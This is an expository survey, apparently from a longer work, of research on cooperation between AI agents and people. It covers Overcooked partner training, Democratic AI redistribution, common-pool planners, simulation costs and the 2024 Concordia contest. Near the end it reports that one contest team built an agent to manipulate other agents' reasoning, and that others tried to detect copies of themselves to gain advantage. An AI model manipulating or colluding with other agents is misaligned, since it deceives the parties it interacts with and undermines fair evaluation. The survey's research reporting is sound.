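Because the 32 agents never meet, some may go round the ring clockwise and others anticlockwise, and the new agent has to cope with both. The early copies act as clumsy or inexperienced partners. The partners are frozen, so only the new agent can adapt.

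The early copies were essential. The table gives the average number of soups delivered in a 540-step episode with partners the agent hadn't met.

| Partner in the test | Trained with early copies | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The number of separately trained partners mattered less. With the human clone, the score rose from 8.4 with four such partners to 10.6 with 32, and hardly improved beyond that.

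Strouse and colleagues then tested the agents with 114 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, another website for paid studies. Each person played 20 one-minute episodes with different types of agent and earned 10 cents per soup. A session took about half an hour and paid $10.74 on average. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than any other teams, including those with an agent trained on a human clone. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others, though their preference over the clone-trained one was barely significant (p = 0.047). One person wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck.

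This result makes the explanation that Carroll and colleagues doubted much more plausible. Training with varied partners can give an agent much of the benefit of human data. The study doesn't show that human data is useless, because the clone-trained agent had little of it. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues, and kept half of that data for testing. They suggest combining the two methods.

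In Fictitious Co-Play, however, all the partners learned to earn the game's reward, so they differ in habits and skill but share the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make, but the person dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils the person's tomato soup. The paper proposes adding partners with a range of preferences, even if some of them score badly. This helps only if the designer can guess roughly what people might want.

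Overcooked has remained a standard test of new methods. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a user study in the ring-shaped kitchen in which only one of the methods beat the average score people reached with an expert human partner, and it did so narrowly (p = 0.045). *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes a method that varies the kitchens as well as the partners. Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that varied kitchens might force agents to learn more general ways of coordinating. The new method scored higher than its rivals with human clones in the five original kitchens. Seventy-three people also played with it and five other agents, including Fictitious Co-Play.

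### Preferring a partner

In Strouse and colleagues' study, people delivered about as many soups with the clone-trained agent as with agents that had trained together in a population. They still clearly preferred the clone-trained agent, which suggests that a team's score doesn't capture everything people care about in a partner.

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee and Fiske (2022) had people play Coins with AI agents. In this game, a player can gain by taking coins of the other's colour. Participants rated how warm and how competent each agent seemed. In psychology, warmth is whether someone appears to mean well, and competence is whether they appear able to act on their intentions. Both impressions helped to predict which agents people preferred, even after allowing for performance. After each episode, participants also chose whether to play the next round with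 the same agent or alone.

Letting people choose whether to interact with an agent would be a useful addition to tests of cooperation. The strangers in *Territory* could not avoid the contest winners' agents. People who could leave would probably do so, and an agent that depends on having partners would then do worse if it treated them badly.

Similar findings come from Hanabi, a card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own and give each other hints. Pairs trained in self-play can invent private codes. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no person would understand at once. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) notes that learned agents slightly outperformed agents with hand-written rules, but that people still considered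 the rule-based agents better teammates. Many of those rules follow conventions that human players use.

Researchers are still working out how to measure what people think of AI teammates. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. In one of its studies, 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a reinforcement learner. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) describes an attempt to predict people's preferences from games that agents play with one another. If this worked, developers could discard unpopular agents before paying anyone to play with them.

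People have also played with learning agents in games that involve conflicts of interest, unlike Overcooked and Hanabi. *Cooperating with machines* (2018) describes a reinforcement-learning algorithm that could also send signals to its partner. In repeated two-player games, it cooperated with people about as well as people cooperate with each other. Its designers credit both the signalling and the learning for this result.

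### A redistribution rule chosen by vote

A trained program can also affect cooperation without being a player. Mechanism design is the economists' term for choosing the rules of an economic or political process so that self-interested people produce a good result. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to search for such a rule.

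Four people play ten rounds. In each round, one player, the "head", receives 10 coins, and the other three, the "tails", each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the group. Everyone decides how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60%. A redistribution rule then divides the fund among the players. Under an equal split, each coin contributed returns 0.4 of a coin to the contributor, as in the earlier common-pot example.

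The researchers compared three existing rules. Strict egalitarian splits the fund equally. Libertarian returns 1.6 coins to each player for every coin that player contributed, which removes the dilemma. Liberal egalitarian divides the fund according to the fraction of their own coins that players contributed. For example, if the head contributes 5 of 10 coins and each of the three tails contributes both of its 2 coins, the fund is 11 × 1.6 = 17.6 coins.

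| Rule | Head receives | Each tail receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head loses half of what they put in. In the experiments, tails quickly learned to contribute more under this rule, but heads did not.

Training a program directly on games with people would have been slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues built virtual players. They used data from about 4,000 people in pilot experiments to train a network that predicts how many coins a player will contribute next, given everyone's earlier contributions and payouts. The pilots also showed that people's votes depended most on their payout relative to their starting coins. A virtual player therefore chose rule A over rule B with a probability that increased with the difference:

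P(vote for A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(a − b)))

Here a and b are the player's total relative payouts under the two rules.

The program that learned the redistribution rule took only the current round's starting coins and contributions as input, and divided the fund into four shares. At each of 10,000 training steps, it ran one batch of simulated games under its own rule and another under the liberal egalitarian rule, then adjusted its rule to win more votes. The researchers chose the liberal egalitarian rule as the opponent because it had won a simulated tournament among many simple rules.

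New groups of people then played under the learned rule and one of its rivals, and voted on which to use in a final paid game. Each rule's chance of selection equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting dishonestly. The learned rule got 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal groups, its share against the liberal egalitarian rule was 47.4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

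The learned rule was also fairly similar to its closest rival. It paid people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but gave them almost nothing unless they contributed about half. Free-riders therefore lost out, and poorer players did well if they contributed. Koster and colleagues also tested the rule against human referees. They trained 61 former players for about an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. The learned rule got 63.3% of the votes. On average, the referees rewarded poorer players too little for contributing generously.

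The researchers also compared the rule trained on human data with one trained on simulated players that tried only to maximize their own return. In unequal groups, the second rule paid the three tails and neglected the head, who soon stopped contributing, so even the tails lost out. Overall, 57.2% of people preferred the rule trained on human data. When everyone started with the same number of coins, people had no clear preference, so training on selfish simulated players would apparently have been good enough in that case.

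Democratic AI may still favour majorities. The three tails always outnumber the head in this game, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a rule trained to win votes could serve a majority at a minority's expense. Here the head could stop contributing, which limited how harshly the program could treat it, but a minority without such leverage would have less protection.

### Recommending connections

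In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) placed people in a network where each person played a cooperation game for real money with those they were connected to. A planner trained with the help of simulation recommended connections to make or break.

With the planner, 13 groups totalling 208 people ended with an average cooperation rate of 77.7%, compared with 42.8% in 11 groups with fixed connections. The planner learned to move defectors into small neighbourhoods that encouraged them to cooperate. This was more conciliatory than separating defectors from cooperators, an obvious strategy that the researchers tested in different forms with another 24 groups.

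Programs with hand-written rules can also work well in this role. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, added bots that intervened in people's choice of partners using only local information. Cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% over the game. The two experiments had different games and starting points, so the similar final rates don't show that the methods are equally good. But the 2020 result suggests that a group can reach a high level of cooperation without a learned planner. The more distinctive result of the 2023 study is that learning produced a less punitive way to reach that level.

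### Keeping a shared pool going

Neither Democratic AI nor the network study had a shared stock that carried over from one round to the next. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues added one in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), which *Nature Communications* published in 2025.

The game starts with a pool of 200 units. In each round, a planner hands out some or all of the pool to four players, who decide how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200, and once it is empty it stays empty. Suppose the planner hands out the whole pool, 50 units to each player. The players can refill it by returning about 143 units between them, and each can then keep about 14 units every round. A player who keeps all 50 earns much more in that round, but if all four do so, the pool is empty and the game ends.

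The researchers started with simple allocation rules of the form

eᵢ = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ/C

where eᵢ is the amount player i receives, R is the size of the pool, cᵢ is what the player returned in the previous round and C is what all four returned. With w = 1, everyone gets the same amount, so free-riding pays. With w = 0, players receive in proportion to what they returned. A player who returns nothing gets nothing from then on and can never recover.

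Both extremes worked badly with people. Under equal allocation, the pool usually collapsed, and all four players were still active at the end in only 5% of games. Proportional allocation kept the pool going until the end in 60% of games, but never with all four players still active. Usually the remaining players harvested undisturbed after one or more had dropped out, much as in Perolat and colleagues' experiments with trained agents.

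Koster and colleagues recorded several hundred games in which people played under various values of w, and trained virtual players to imitate those people. They then trained a planner in games with the virtual players. The planner had a memory of the current game, and its reward was the total that players kept over all rounds.

The planner learned to share more equally when the pool was large and to favour people who returned more when the pool was small. When someone defected, it typically cut them off for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer to bring them back. In the first experiment, 160 groups of people played, 40 under each of three simple rules and 40 under the planner. Groups with the planner kept about two and a half times as much as those with the best simple rule, and shared it more equally than groups with proportional allocation. But the planner didn't keep significantly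 more people active than the rule with w = 0.5.

Koster and colleagues then tried to write down what the planner had learned. They kept the formula above but let w depend on the size of the pool:

w = (R/200)²²

At a pool of 180, w is about 0.1, so allocation is almost entirely proportional. It rises to about 0.32 at 190 and to 1 when the pool is full. This one-line rule lets the pool recover first, then gives everyone enough to take part again.

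In a second experiment with people, groups earned about as much under this rule as under the planner, and their earnings were more equal. The researchers then retrained the planner with data from 453 more groups. People earned slightly more under the new version than under the simple rule, but their earnings were again less equal. Participants strongly preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. This may be partly because the researchers explained such rules to participants but couldn't explain a neural network nearly as well.

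### Small stakes and simple rules

Participants in these experiments played for small amounts of real money. Democratic AI paid up to £8 for 20 to 30 minutes, and the common-pool study paid about £15 an hour. Participants lost part of a bonus under a bad redistribution rule, but people can lose their homes under a bad tax rule. The researchers also assigned starting wealth at random, and people who believe they earned their money might object more strongly to a rule that ignores how much of it they contributed.

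The samples were large but narrow. Koster and colleagues recruited the participants in Democratic AI from two online platforms in Britain and the United States, and both of their studies excluded games that a player abandoned, about 10% of games in the common-pool study. The virtual players predicted the results with new participants very accurately, even under the one-line rule, which didn't exist when the researchers collected the training data. This is impressive evidence that the method works for this game and this population, but it doesn't show how people elsewhere would respond, or people who had months to look for loopholes.

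In a final experiment, 80 groups played three common-pool games in a row, under either the retrained planner or proportional allocation. Earnings grew from game to game under the planner and fell under proportional allocation. So people didn't quickly learn to exploit the planner, though the test lasted only three short games.

Because the simple rule succeeded, these results are more useful outside the laboratory. A government or a fishing cooperative could debate a formula and predict its effects, and wouldn't need to put a neural network in charge. The rule's success also narrows what can be claimed for reinforcement learning. The learned planner mainly helped the researchers find a rule they hadn't thought of, and they describe its role as informing policymakers. Crediting the learning with more would require knowing whether an economist with the same virtual players could have found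 the formula by trying out simple rules.

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) describes a planner for large networks and reduces what the planner learned to simple rules. Its simulated players follow a standard formula from evolutionary game theory rather than imitating people. Given how badly the rule trained on selfish players did in unequal groups, these rules should be tested with people before anyone relies on them.

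### Language models as mediators and partners

A language model can take part in a group's discussion, which the planners above couldn't do. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested a chat assistant in online conversations about a divisive political topic. The assistant suggested ways to rephrase a message, which the person could accept, edit or ignore. In a randomized trial, giving one person the assistant improved the other person's opinion of the conversation. Both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, but neither changed position on the policy.

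The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, mediates between the members of a group. Members write their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafts statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picks the one with the most support overall. Members then criticize this statement, and the language model revises it. Participants tended to prefer the resulting statements to those that human mediators wrote.

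The method is much like Democratic AI, since both use data from people to predict what a group will approve of, and then search for it. But participants lose nothing by agreeing on a statement. Neither the chat assistant nor the Habermas Machine was tested on people who had to choose between their own money and the group's, so these results don't show that a language model can stop a group from free-riding or emptying a shared pool.

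In the 2026 Hanabi study, people were paired with a reinforcement learner and a rule-based agent, and the Overcooked study of the same year compared agents trained for the game. *CooT* (2025) comes somewhat closer to how language models work. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which adapts to a partner from the record of their play, without retraining. In its user study, people played with seven different agents in each of three kitchens.

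A language model might avoid some of the failures of self-play, such as inventing a private code for hints, because its training text contains many human conventions. But it might still fail to notice which way a person is walking round the kitchen, or to get out of the way in time. Using the methods of the 2019 and 2021 studies, researchers could have the same people play with a language model and a Fictitious Co-Play agent, then compare the scores and ask the players which partner they would choose again.

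## Paying for the computation

Strouse and colleagues trained 32 partner agents for a billion steps each, then paid 114 people about $1,200 in total to take part in their Overcooked study. Needing this much computation limited who could run experiments with trained agents and how often they could repeat them.

### A billion steps per agent

Leibo and colleagues gave each agent a billion steps of training in 2021, which is a million episodes in most Melting Pot games, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps. All the players in a game trained together, and each needed its own view and decision at every step. A training run therefore required seven billion decisions in Clean Up, which has seven players, and sixteen billion in the open version of Commons Harvest, which has sixteen.

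Each view was a colour image of 88 × 88 pixels, or 23,232 numbers. The image covered only 11 × 11 squares of the map, at 8 × 8 pixels per square, and the agent's network had to learn which patterns of pixels meant an apple or a wall.

In the 2021 experiment, training selfish agents with three learning methods in 21 games took 63 runs. The prosocial agents and the exploiters brought the total to well over 150, not counting the bots. In 2022, Agapiou and colleagues trained agents three times in each of more than 50 worlds, so a single type of selfish agent took about as many runs as the whole 2021 experiment.

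Much of this work ran on CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in any computer. Programs on the CPUs ran the games, chose the agents' moves with a recent copy of their networks, and passed the results to a graphics processor (GPU), which updated the networks. A CPU has relatively few cores, and each core can run only one game at a time, so playing many games at once takes many CPUs.

For *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues measured a single copy of Melting Pot's Clean Up at about 2,700 steps per second with agents that moved at random. At that speed, a billion steps take more than four days, and training the agents adds to that time. They estimated that a billion training steps of Coins, which has only two players, would take about 150 hours with RLlib and 1,300 hours with Stable-Baselines3, two free training programs, on a machine with 14 CPU cores and one Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU.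 Even at the faster rate, 63 runs would take about thirteen months on that machine.

Guo and colleagues say that training in Melting Pot takes either more than 1,000 CPUs or a very long time. They don't explain the figure, and the Melting Pot paper doesn't give a number of processors, but the figure is probably well informed because Leibo is an author of both papers.

A laboratory inside Google could pay for this, and the ten researchers who wrote the Melting Pot paper all worked at DeepMind or Google Brain. Other groups had less computing power, and they lacked the code for the three learning methods because the researchers had not released it. Academic teams in the 2023 contest saved computation by shrinking the images. According to Guo and colleagues, all of them reduced each square to a single pixel, which left 121 pixels per image instead of 7,744.

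In *JaxMARL*, Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) link slow experiments to weak testing. They cite an analysis of 75 recent papers on multi-agent learning, half of which used only one environment and another 30% only two. Slow experiments are probably not the only reason, since setting up another environment also takes work, but they do give researchers a reason to test in fewer environments.

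### Moving the games onto the GPU

A GPU can do the same calculation on thousands of sets of numbers at once. This suits neural networks, which consist mostly of large, regular calculations, but not ordinary game programs, which handle players and objects one at a time and follow different instructions depending on the situation in the game.

JAX, a programming library from Google, makes it easier to run a game on a GPU, but someone has to rewrite the game first. In Clean Up, an array of numbers can record what each square contains. The rules then become a function that takes this array and the players' moves and returns the next state of the game. JAX can convert this function into one that advances thousands of games at once, and compile it for the GPU. The agents' networks are on the same chip, so no data has to travel between CPU and GPU during training.

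The arrays have a fixed size, so the method is awkward for games in which the number of agents changes. Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge that very large observations are also a problem. This is probably because thousands of copies have to fit into the GPU's memory at once. The method is therefore a poor match for Melting Pot, where the observations are images.

JaxMARL contains rewritten versions of Overcooked, Hanabi and several other games. In a simple game where dots move around a plane, it trained agents about 14 times as fast as existing software. Rutherford and colleagues also report a 12,500-fold speedup, but this applies when many training runs share one GPU, so a researcher who needs only one trained group of agents gains far less. A single run of Q-learning in the dot game took 130 seconds, compared with over an hour in PyMARL, an older library. With a related method, 1,024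 groups trained side by side all finished within 198 seconds.

Only two of JaxMARL's environments are social dilemmas: the Coin Game and STORM, which resembles Melting Pot's "in the Matrix" games. JaxMARL has no game in which agents must clean a river or protect an orchard. *SocialJax*, which was released in 2025 and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, filled this gap with nine games. The table gives Guo and colleagues' measurements of how many steps per second some of these games reach when agents move at random.

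| Game | Melting Pot, one copy | SocialJax, one copy | SocialJax, 128 copies | SocialJax, 4,096 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12,000 | 2,000 | 260,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Commons Harvest (open) | 3,700 | 1,200 | 110,000 | 790,000 |
| Clean Up | 2,700 | 1,100 | 100,000 | 610,000 |

A single copy of an environment runs more slowly in SocialJax than in Melting Pot, so the whole speedup comes from running many copies at once. The speedup levels off as copies are added. In Clean Up, quadrupling the copies from 1,024 to 4,096 raised the speed by only about 40%.

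### How much faster training became

Guo and colleagues say that SocialJax trains agents at least 50 times as fast as Melting Pot 2.0. On a machine with 14 CPU cores and one A100, it finished a billion steps of Coins within three hours, compared with an estimated 150 hours for RLlib. In Clean Up, they report a speedup of 50 to 140 times. The appendix gives a range of 30 to 800 times across programs, and the low end is below the claimed minimum of 50.

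The comparison has other weaknesses. Guo and colleagues estimated Melting Pot's time for a billion steps by extrapolating from its measured speed. Melting Pot's agents also had to process images, while SocialJax gives agents a grid of numbers that directly encodes what each square contains. This simpler input makes the network's task easier, so some of the gain doesn't come from JAX.

The hardware also favoured SocialJax, because 14 cores are very few for a suite that relies on CPUs. If RLlib's speed rose in proportion to the number of cores, it would need about 700 to match the three hours. DeepMind could presumably have used that many, so the new tools made much less difference to its researchers than to a university group with one good GPU. That group could finish 63 runs at the Coins rate in eight days instead of thirteen months.

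Faster simulation alone won't reduce the time much further. At 3.4 million steps per second, a billion steps of Coins take about five minutes, so most of the three hours probably goes to running and updating the agents' networks.

### SocialJax's first results

Guo and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a widely used method that changes a policy in small steps. The table's first two columns of numbers show average returns when agents learned from their own reward and when they learned from the group's. The last column comes from reward exchange, described earlier, and shows the smallest weight on another player's points, relative to an agent's own, that produced a result within 5% of the best.

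| Game | Own reward | Group's reward | Smallest weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 164 | ½ |
| Commons Harvest (open) | 67 | 420 | 1 |
| Commons Harvest (closed) | 71 | 338 | ¾ |
| Clean Up | 0 | 970 | ½ |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 726 | ¼ |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 505 | 1 |

In Coop Mining, a player can dig up iron alone for 1 point or gold together with others for 8 points each. Selfish players also benefit from mining gold, so a little sharing is enough. In Gift Refinement, tokens triple when a player gives them away, but the recipient doesn't have to give any back, and agents did well only when they valued everyone's points equally. Commons Harvest needed less sharing when walls divided the apples into rooms, which fits the 2017 finding that territories help protect the apples.

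More concern for others did not always increase returns. When Guo and colleagues trained agents to favour the other players as strongly as possible, the return in the open Commons Harvest was 255, compared with 420 for agents that shared the group's reward. The researchers suggest that extreme altruists leave apples for one another that nobody picks. Such a group would still score highly on their measure of cooperation in this game, which is the number of apples left on the map.

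### What the faster versions left out

The lack of images probably does not matter much, because recognising an apple from its pixels has little to do with cooperation. The academic teams in the contest had already discarded most of the pixels.

The nine games are a narrower test than Melting Pot 2.0, which has more than 50. Their maps also differ from the originals, so their scores aren't comparable with the older ones. Rutherford and colleagues checked their version of Overcooked more strictly. They trained agents in it, tested them in both that version and the original, and found similar scores.

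The most serious omission is Melting Pot's test with unfamiliar partners. Guo and colleagues mention it in their abstract, but measure their own agents with the partners they trained with. By default, one network controls all the players in a game, so each agent meets only copies of itself. The Schelling diagrams come closest to this test, because they mix cooperators and defectors from separate training runs.

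The computation required can't be the reason for this omission. Background populations take extra training runs, and SocialJax makes those runs fast. A group with one GPU could now train dozens of varied partners and reserve them for testing, but someone would still have to design the partners' behaviour and check it.

### Paying for each decision

A language model arrives already trained, at its developer's expense, and the experimenter pays when it plays. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues placed five copies of a model in a game for five trials of up to 400 steps. They repeated this with three random seeds, each of which produced a different map and different hidden rules. Every agent needs one call to the model per step, so the maximum for one model in one game is:

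5 agents × 5 trials × 400 steps × 3 seeds = 30,000 calls

The actual number of calls is somewhat lower in the harvesting game, where the program skips agents that are serving a time-out and ends a trial once no apples remain. Eight models in two games need at most 480,000 calls. Checking that the games are social dilemmas took more calls per model, up to 180,000 per game, because it required three seeds for each of six mixtures of cooperators and defectors. The researchers ran this check with only one model, GPT-6-Luna.

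A training run in Melting Pot's Clean Up involves more than 200,000 times as many decisions as those 30,000 calls. But each of its decisions comes from a very small network, while a language model must read several pages of rules and observations and may reason at length before it answers. The 30,000 calls cover 6,000 steps of the game. SocialJax, at the highest speed in the table above, simulates that many steps of Clean Up in about a hundredth of a second. A faster simulator would therefore save almost nothing, because nearly all the cost comes from running the language model.

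Most of the money spent on a trained agent goes to training, so additional test episodes are cheap. The final of the 2023 contest could therefore use 80 episodes in each of 51 scenarios. With a language model, each additional episode costs as much as the first. Guo and colleagues don't report what their calls cost, but at one cent per call, their main comparison of eight models would cost up to $4,800 with the three seeds they used, or up to $32,000 with 20.

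Three seeds are few, particularly when each one also changes the map. If a model does well on one seed and badly on another, the second map may have been harder, or the model may have happened to make different choices. Playing the same map several times would separate these explanations, but each repetition costs more money. The Melting Pot experiments also had only one to three training runs per method and game, but each trained group could be tested any number of times, so chance within an episode mattered less.

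The length of each decision also affected how the models played. Guo and colleagues switched off DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's reasoning mode because it often produced excessively long reasoning, and they limited the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, to 3,000 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning per call. These restrictions are sensible, but they mean the models did not all have the same opportunity to reason.

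### Whether cost caused the move to language models

The dates are consistent with cost being one reason researchers turned to language models. That shift began in 2023, and JaxMARL, which appeared in November of that year, included almost no social dilemmas. By the time SocialJax offered fast versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest, the organisers of the Melting Pot contest had moved to language-model agents. In those years, a group without hundreds of CPUs may well have found it cheaper to study cooperation with a few thousand calls to a model.

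But researchers' choices after training became fast suggest otherwise. Guo, Leibo and Yali Du worked on both *SocialJax* and *OpenSocialJax*. They had a fast way to train agents in these games, but they used the next version to test language models. They say they did so because the models can reason about unfamiliar rules and revise their plans. They also say that training agents to adapt to the hidden rules remains an open problem, even though the new games run in JAX too.

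I think cost made language models easier to adopt but was not the main reason researchers switched to them. SocialJax came too late to influence the first researchers who switched, and its developers' choice suggests that an earlier release would not have stopped most of them from switching.

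## Rebuilding the partner test in text for language models

In autumn 2024, a year after the Melting Pot contest for trained agents, many of the same organisers held a contest for language-model agents. They still tested agents with unfamiliar partners but replaced the simulated worlds with situations described in words, and contestants no longer trained the agents.

### Written dilemmas

*Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023), an early attempt to measure cooperation in language models, was more like an exam than a game. It gave models short written situations and had them choose what one party should do. In one, two technology companies decide whether to share their patents. Each situation had to match the structure of a known game, because defecting may be rational in a single prisoner's dilemma but not in one that repeats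 indefinitely.

Such situations were hard to write. Chan and colleagues found numerical payoffs awkward to turn into stories, so they broke the prisoner's dilemma down into three statements about the parties' incentives, each of which a writer had to justify. After hand-editing the prisoner's dilemmas that paid crowdworkers wrote, they still kept only 58%. They also had a version of GPT-3 write 400, of which crowdworkers accepted 34%. Some of those may have been wrong, because the judges were unreliable and, in the worst case, accepted 85% of the faulty prisoner's dilemmas as correct.

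Larger GPT-3 models tuned to follow instructions tended to pick options that looked cooperative. However, they were answering questions about a situation, and no partner reacted to their choices.

### How Concordia works

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, December 2023) presented Concordia, an open-source library for simulating groups of characters who act and speak in ordinary language. Several of its developers, including Vezhnevets, Agapiou and Leibo, had also built Melting Pot.

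Concordia borrows its structure from tabletop role-playing games, in which players say what their characters try to do and a game master decides what happens. Here a language model acts as game master. Each round has four steps:

1. An agent receives a description of what its character can see and hear.
2. The scaffold looks up relevant memories, may ask the language model to summarise or reason about them, and assembles a prompt. The model replies with what the character attempts to do.
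3. The game master decides what comes of the attempt and writes a short statement of the event.
4. The characters receive new observations based on that event.

Suppose a merchant with two apples announces that she is selling ten. If the program keeps count of her apples, the game master can rule that the sale fails. Concordia's developers call such quantities, including money, grounded variables. But no variable records whether a speech should win over a village, so that outcome depends on the language model's judgement. Relying on the model's judgement lets the simulation handle actions its designer never thought of, which a grid world with eight possible moves can't do.

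### The design of the 2024 contest

Nine of the fourteen organisers that the Cooperative AI Foundation listed for the new contest had co-written the report on the 2023 one. In their proposal, on NeurIPS's *The Concordia Contest* page, the organisers gave a practical reason for switching to language models. The models were improving quickly and people would soon have personal agents built on them, so it would matter whether those agents cooperated well with people and other machines. The organisers called the Melting Pot contest a success and didn't suggest that research on trained agents had reached a dead end.

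Smith and colleagues describe five substrates, all of which leave room for both cooperation and selfishness.

| Substrate | What the characters do | Main tension |
|---|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose which pub to visit, and a pub may unexpectedly be closed | Being together or going to one's favourite pub |
| Haggling | Two to four fruit merchants bargain over prices | A better price or a better chance of a deal |
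| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike for higher wages | Joining the strike or earning a day's pay |
| State Formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | The alliance's needs or the villagers' own demands |
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play a prisoner's dilemma, chicken or stag hunt | Depends on the game |

As in Melting Pot, each scenario combined a substrate with a background population, in resident or visitor mode. The organisers wrote the background players to imitate familiar human behaviour, such as naive generosity, stubbornness, or cooperating only with those who cooperate. Most offered some chance of mutual gain, but a few didn't, to test whether an agent could avoid being exploited.

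Contestants developed their agents on public scenarios, and the final evaluation used 14 hidden ones. The hidden scenarios had different times, places, numbers of players and background players, whereas Melting Pot had changed only the partners. Each character also had its own memories and personality, which contestants couldn't know in advance.

Every agent ran on Gemma 2, a small Google language model with 9 billion parameters. The organisers chose it because it performed best for its price among the models they considered. They also limited how many calls an agent could make per step. Contestants therefore competed only on their scaffolds, and most of the scaffolds they described were instructions for reasoning. For example, the third-placed agent rated the possible loss from each action from 0 to 10, then chose the action with the smallest expected loss.

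### Scoring by individual return again

The paper's formal protocol scores an agent by the proportion of players who end up cooperating. In the contest, a program based on a language model converted each scenario's events into points for individual players, and the ranking depended on the points the submitted agents earned. As in 2023, the organisers relied on the scenarios to make cooperation the way to score highly. They recalculated the ranking under several voting rules, but these all compare agents' own scores, so they don't measure how the background players fared.

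Some contestants again looked for ways around the intended solution. One team described its strategy as adversarial, aiming to manipulate the other agents' reasoning by repeating their statements in altered form. Two others tried to detect copies of their own agent, much as the winners of the 2023 contest had done. This time it brought no obvious advantage, and they finished 20th and 23rd out of 26. Perhaps the scenarios rewarded dealing with unfamiliar agents, as intended, or perhaps Gemma 2 couldn't carry out the detection strategy.

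### Results

The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The agents' average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in a scenario and 1 the highest. The 2023 contest used a different scale, so its scores can't be compared with this one. An agent may be unable to reach the maximum if its partner refuses every reasonable deal.

A comparison with the organisers' ready-made "rational agent" is more informative. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* page, 15 submissions did better than the best baseline. Smith and colleagues' statistical analysis found that only five were significantly better than the rational agent. The main ranking used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of d points predicts a win rate of

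1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The top submission was rated 1,588 points and the rational agent 1,477. On the usual scale, the top submission would be expected to outscore the rational agent about 65% of the time, and even the lowest-rated entry only about 73% of the time. With the language model fixed, the choice of scaffold made a fairly modest difference.

The paper refers to both five and six finalists, but its tables show six: the top five submissions and the rational agent. The finalists played with one another, and their order changed a great deal.

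| Agent | Rank before the final | Elo before the final | Elo in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| cgcal | 4 | 1,564 | 1,561 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 1,577 | 1,538 |
| Loss aversion agent | 5 | 1,562 | 1,533 |
| super_agent | 3 | 1,566 | 1,476 |
| Rational agent | 16 | 1,477 | 1,459 |
| Megamind | 1 | 1,588 | 1,433 |

Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, built the winning agent, cgcal. It looked for common ground between the other players while considering its own expected profit. Megamind chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents. It led the first ranking but came last by Elo in the final, behind the baseline, although it placed fourth under three voting rules. Elo ratings are noisy when agents are this close, but the reversal still supports Melting Pot's main idea that success with one set of partners is weak evidence of success with another.

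### Persuasion and enforcing norms

Before the contest, the organisers tagged each substrate with the skills they expected it to require. The average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower where a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was also the main ability that separated the best agents from the rational agent. The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

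With only five substrates, it is hard to tell whether these agents did badly because they lacked a skill or because the situation was difficult. Haggling is the only substrate without the persuasion tag, so low persuasion scores could partly mean that Haggling was easier than the other four. Likewise, only Reality Show has the tag for following conventions, and only Pub Coordination has the coordination tag.

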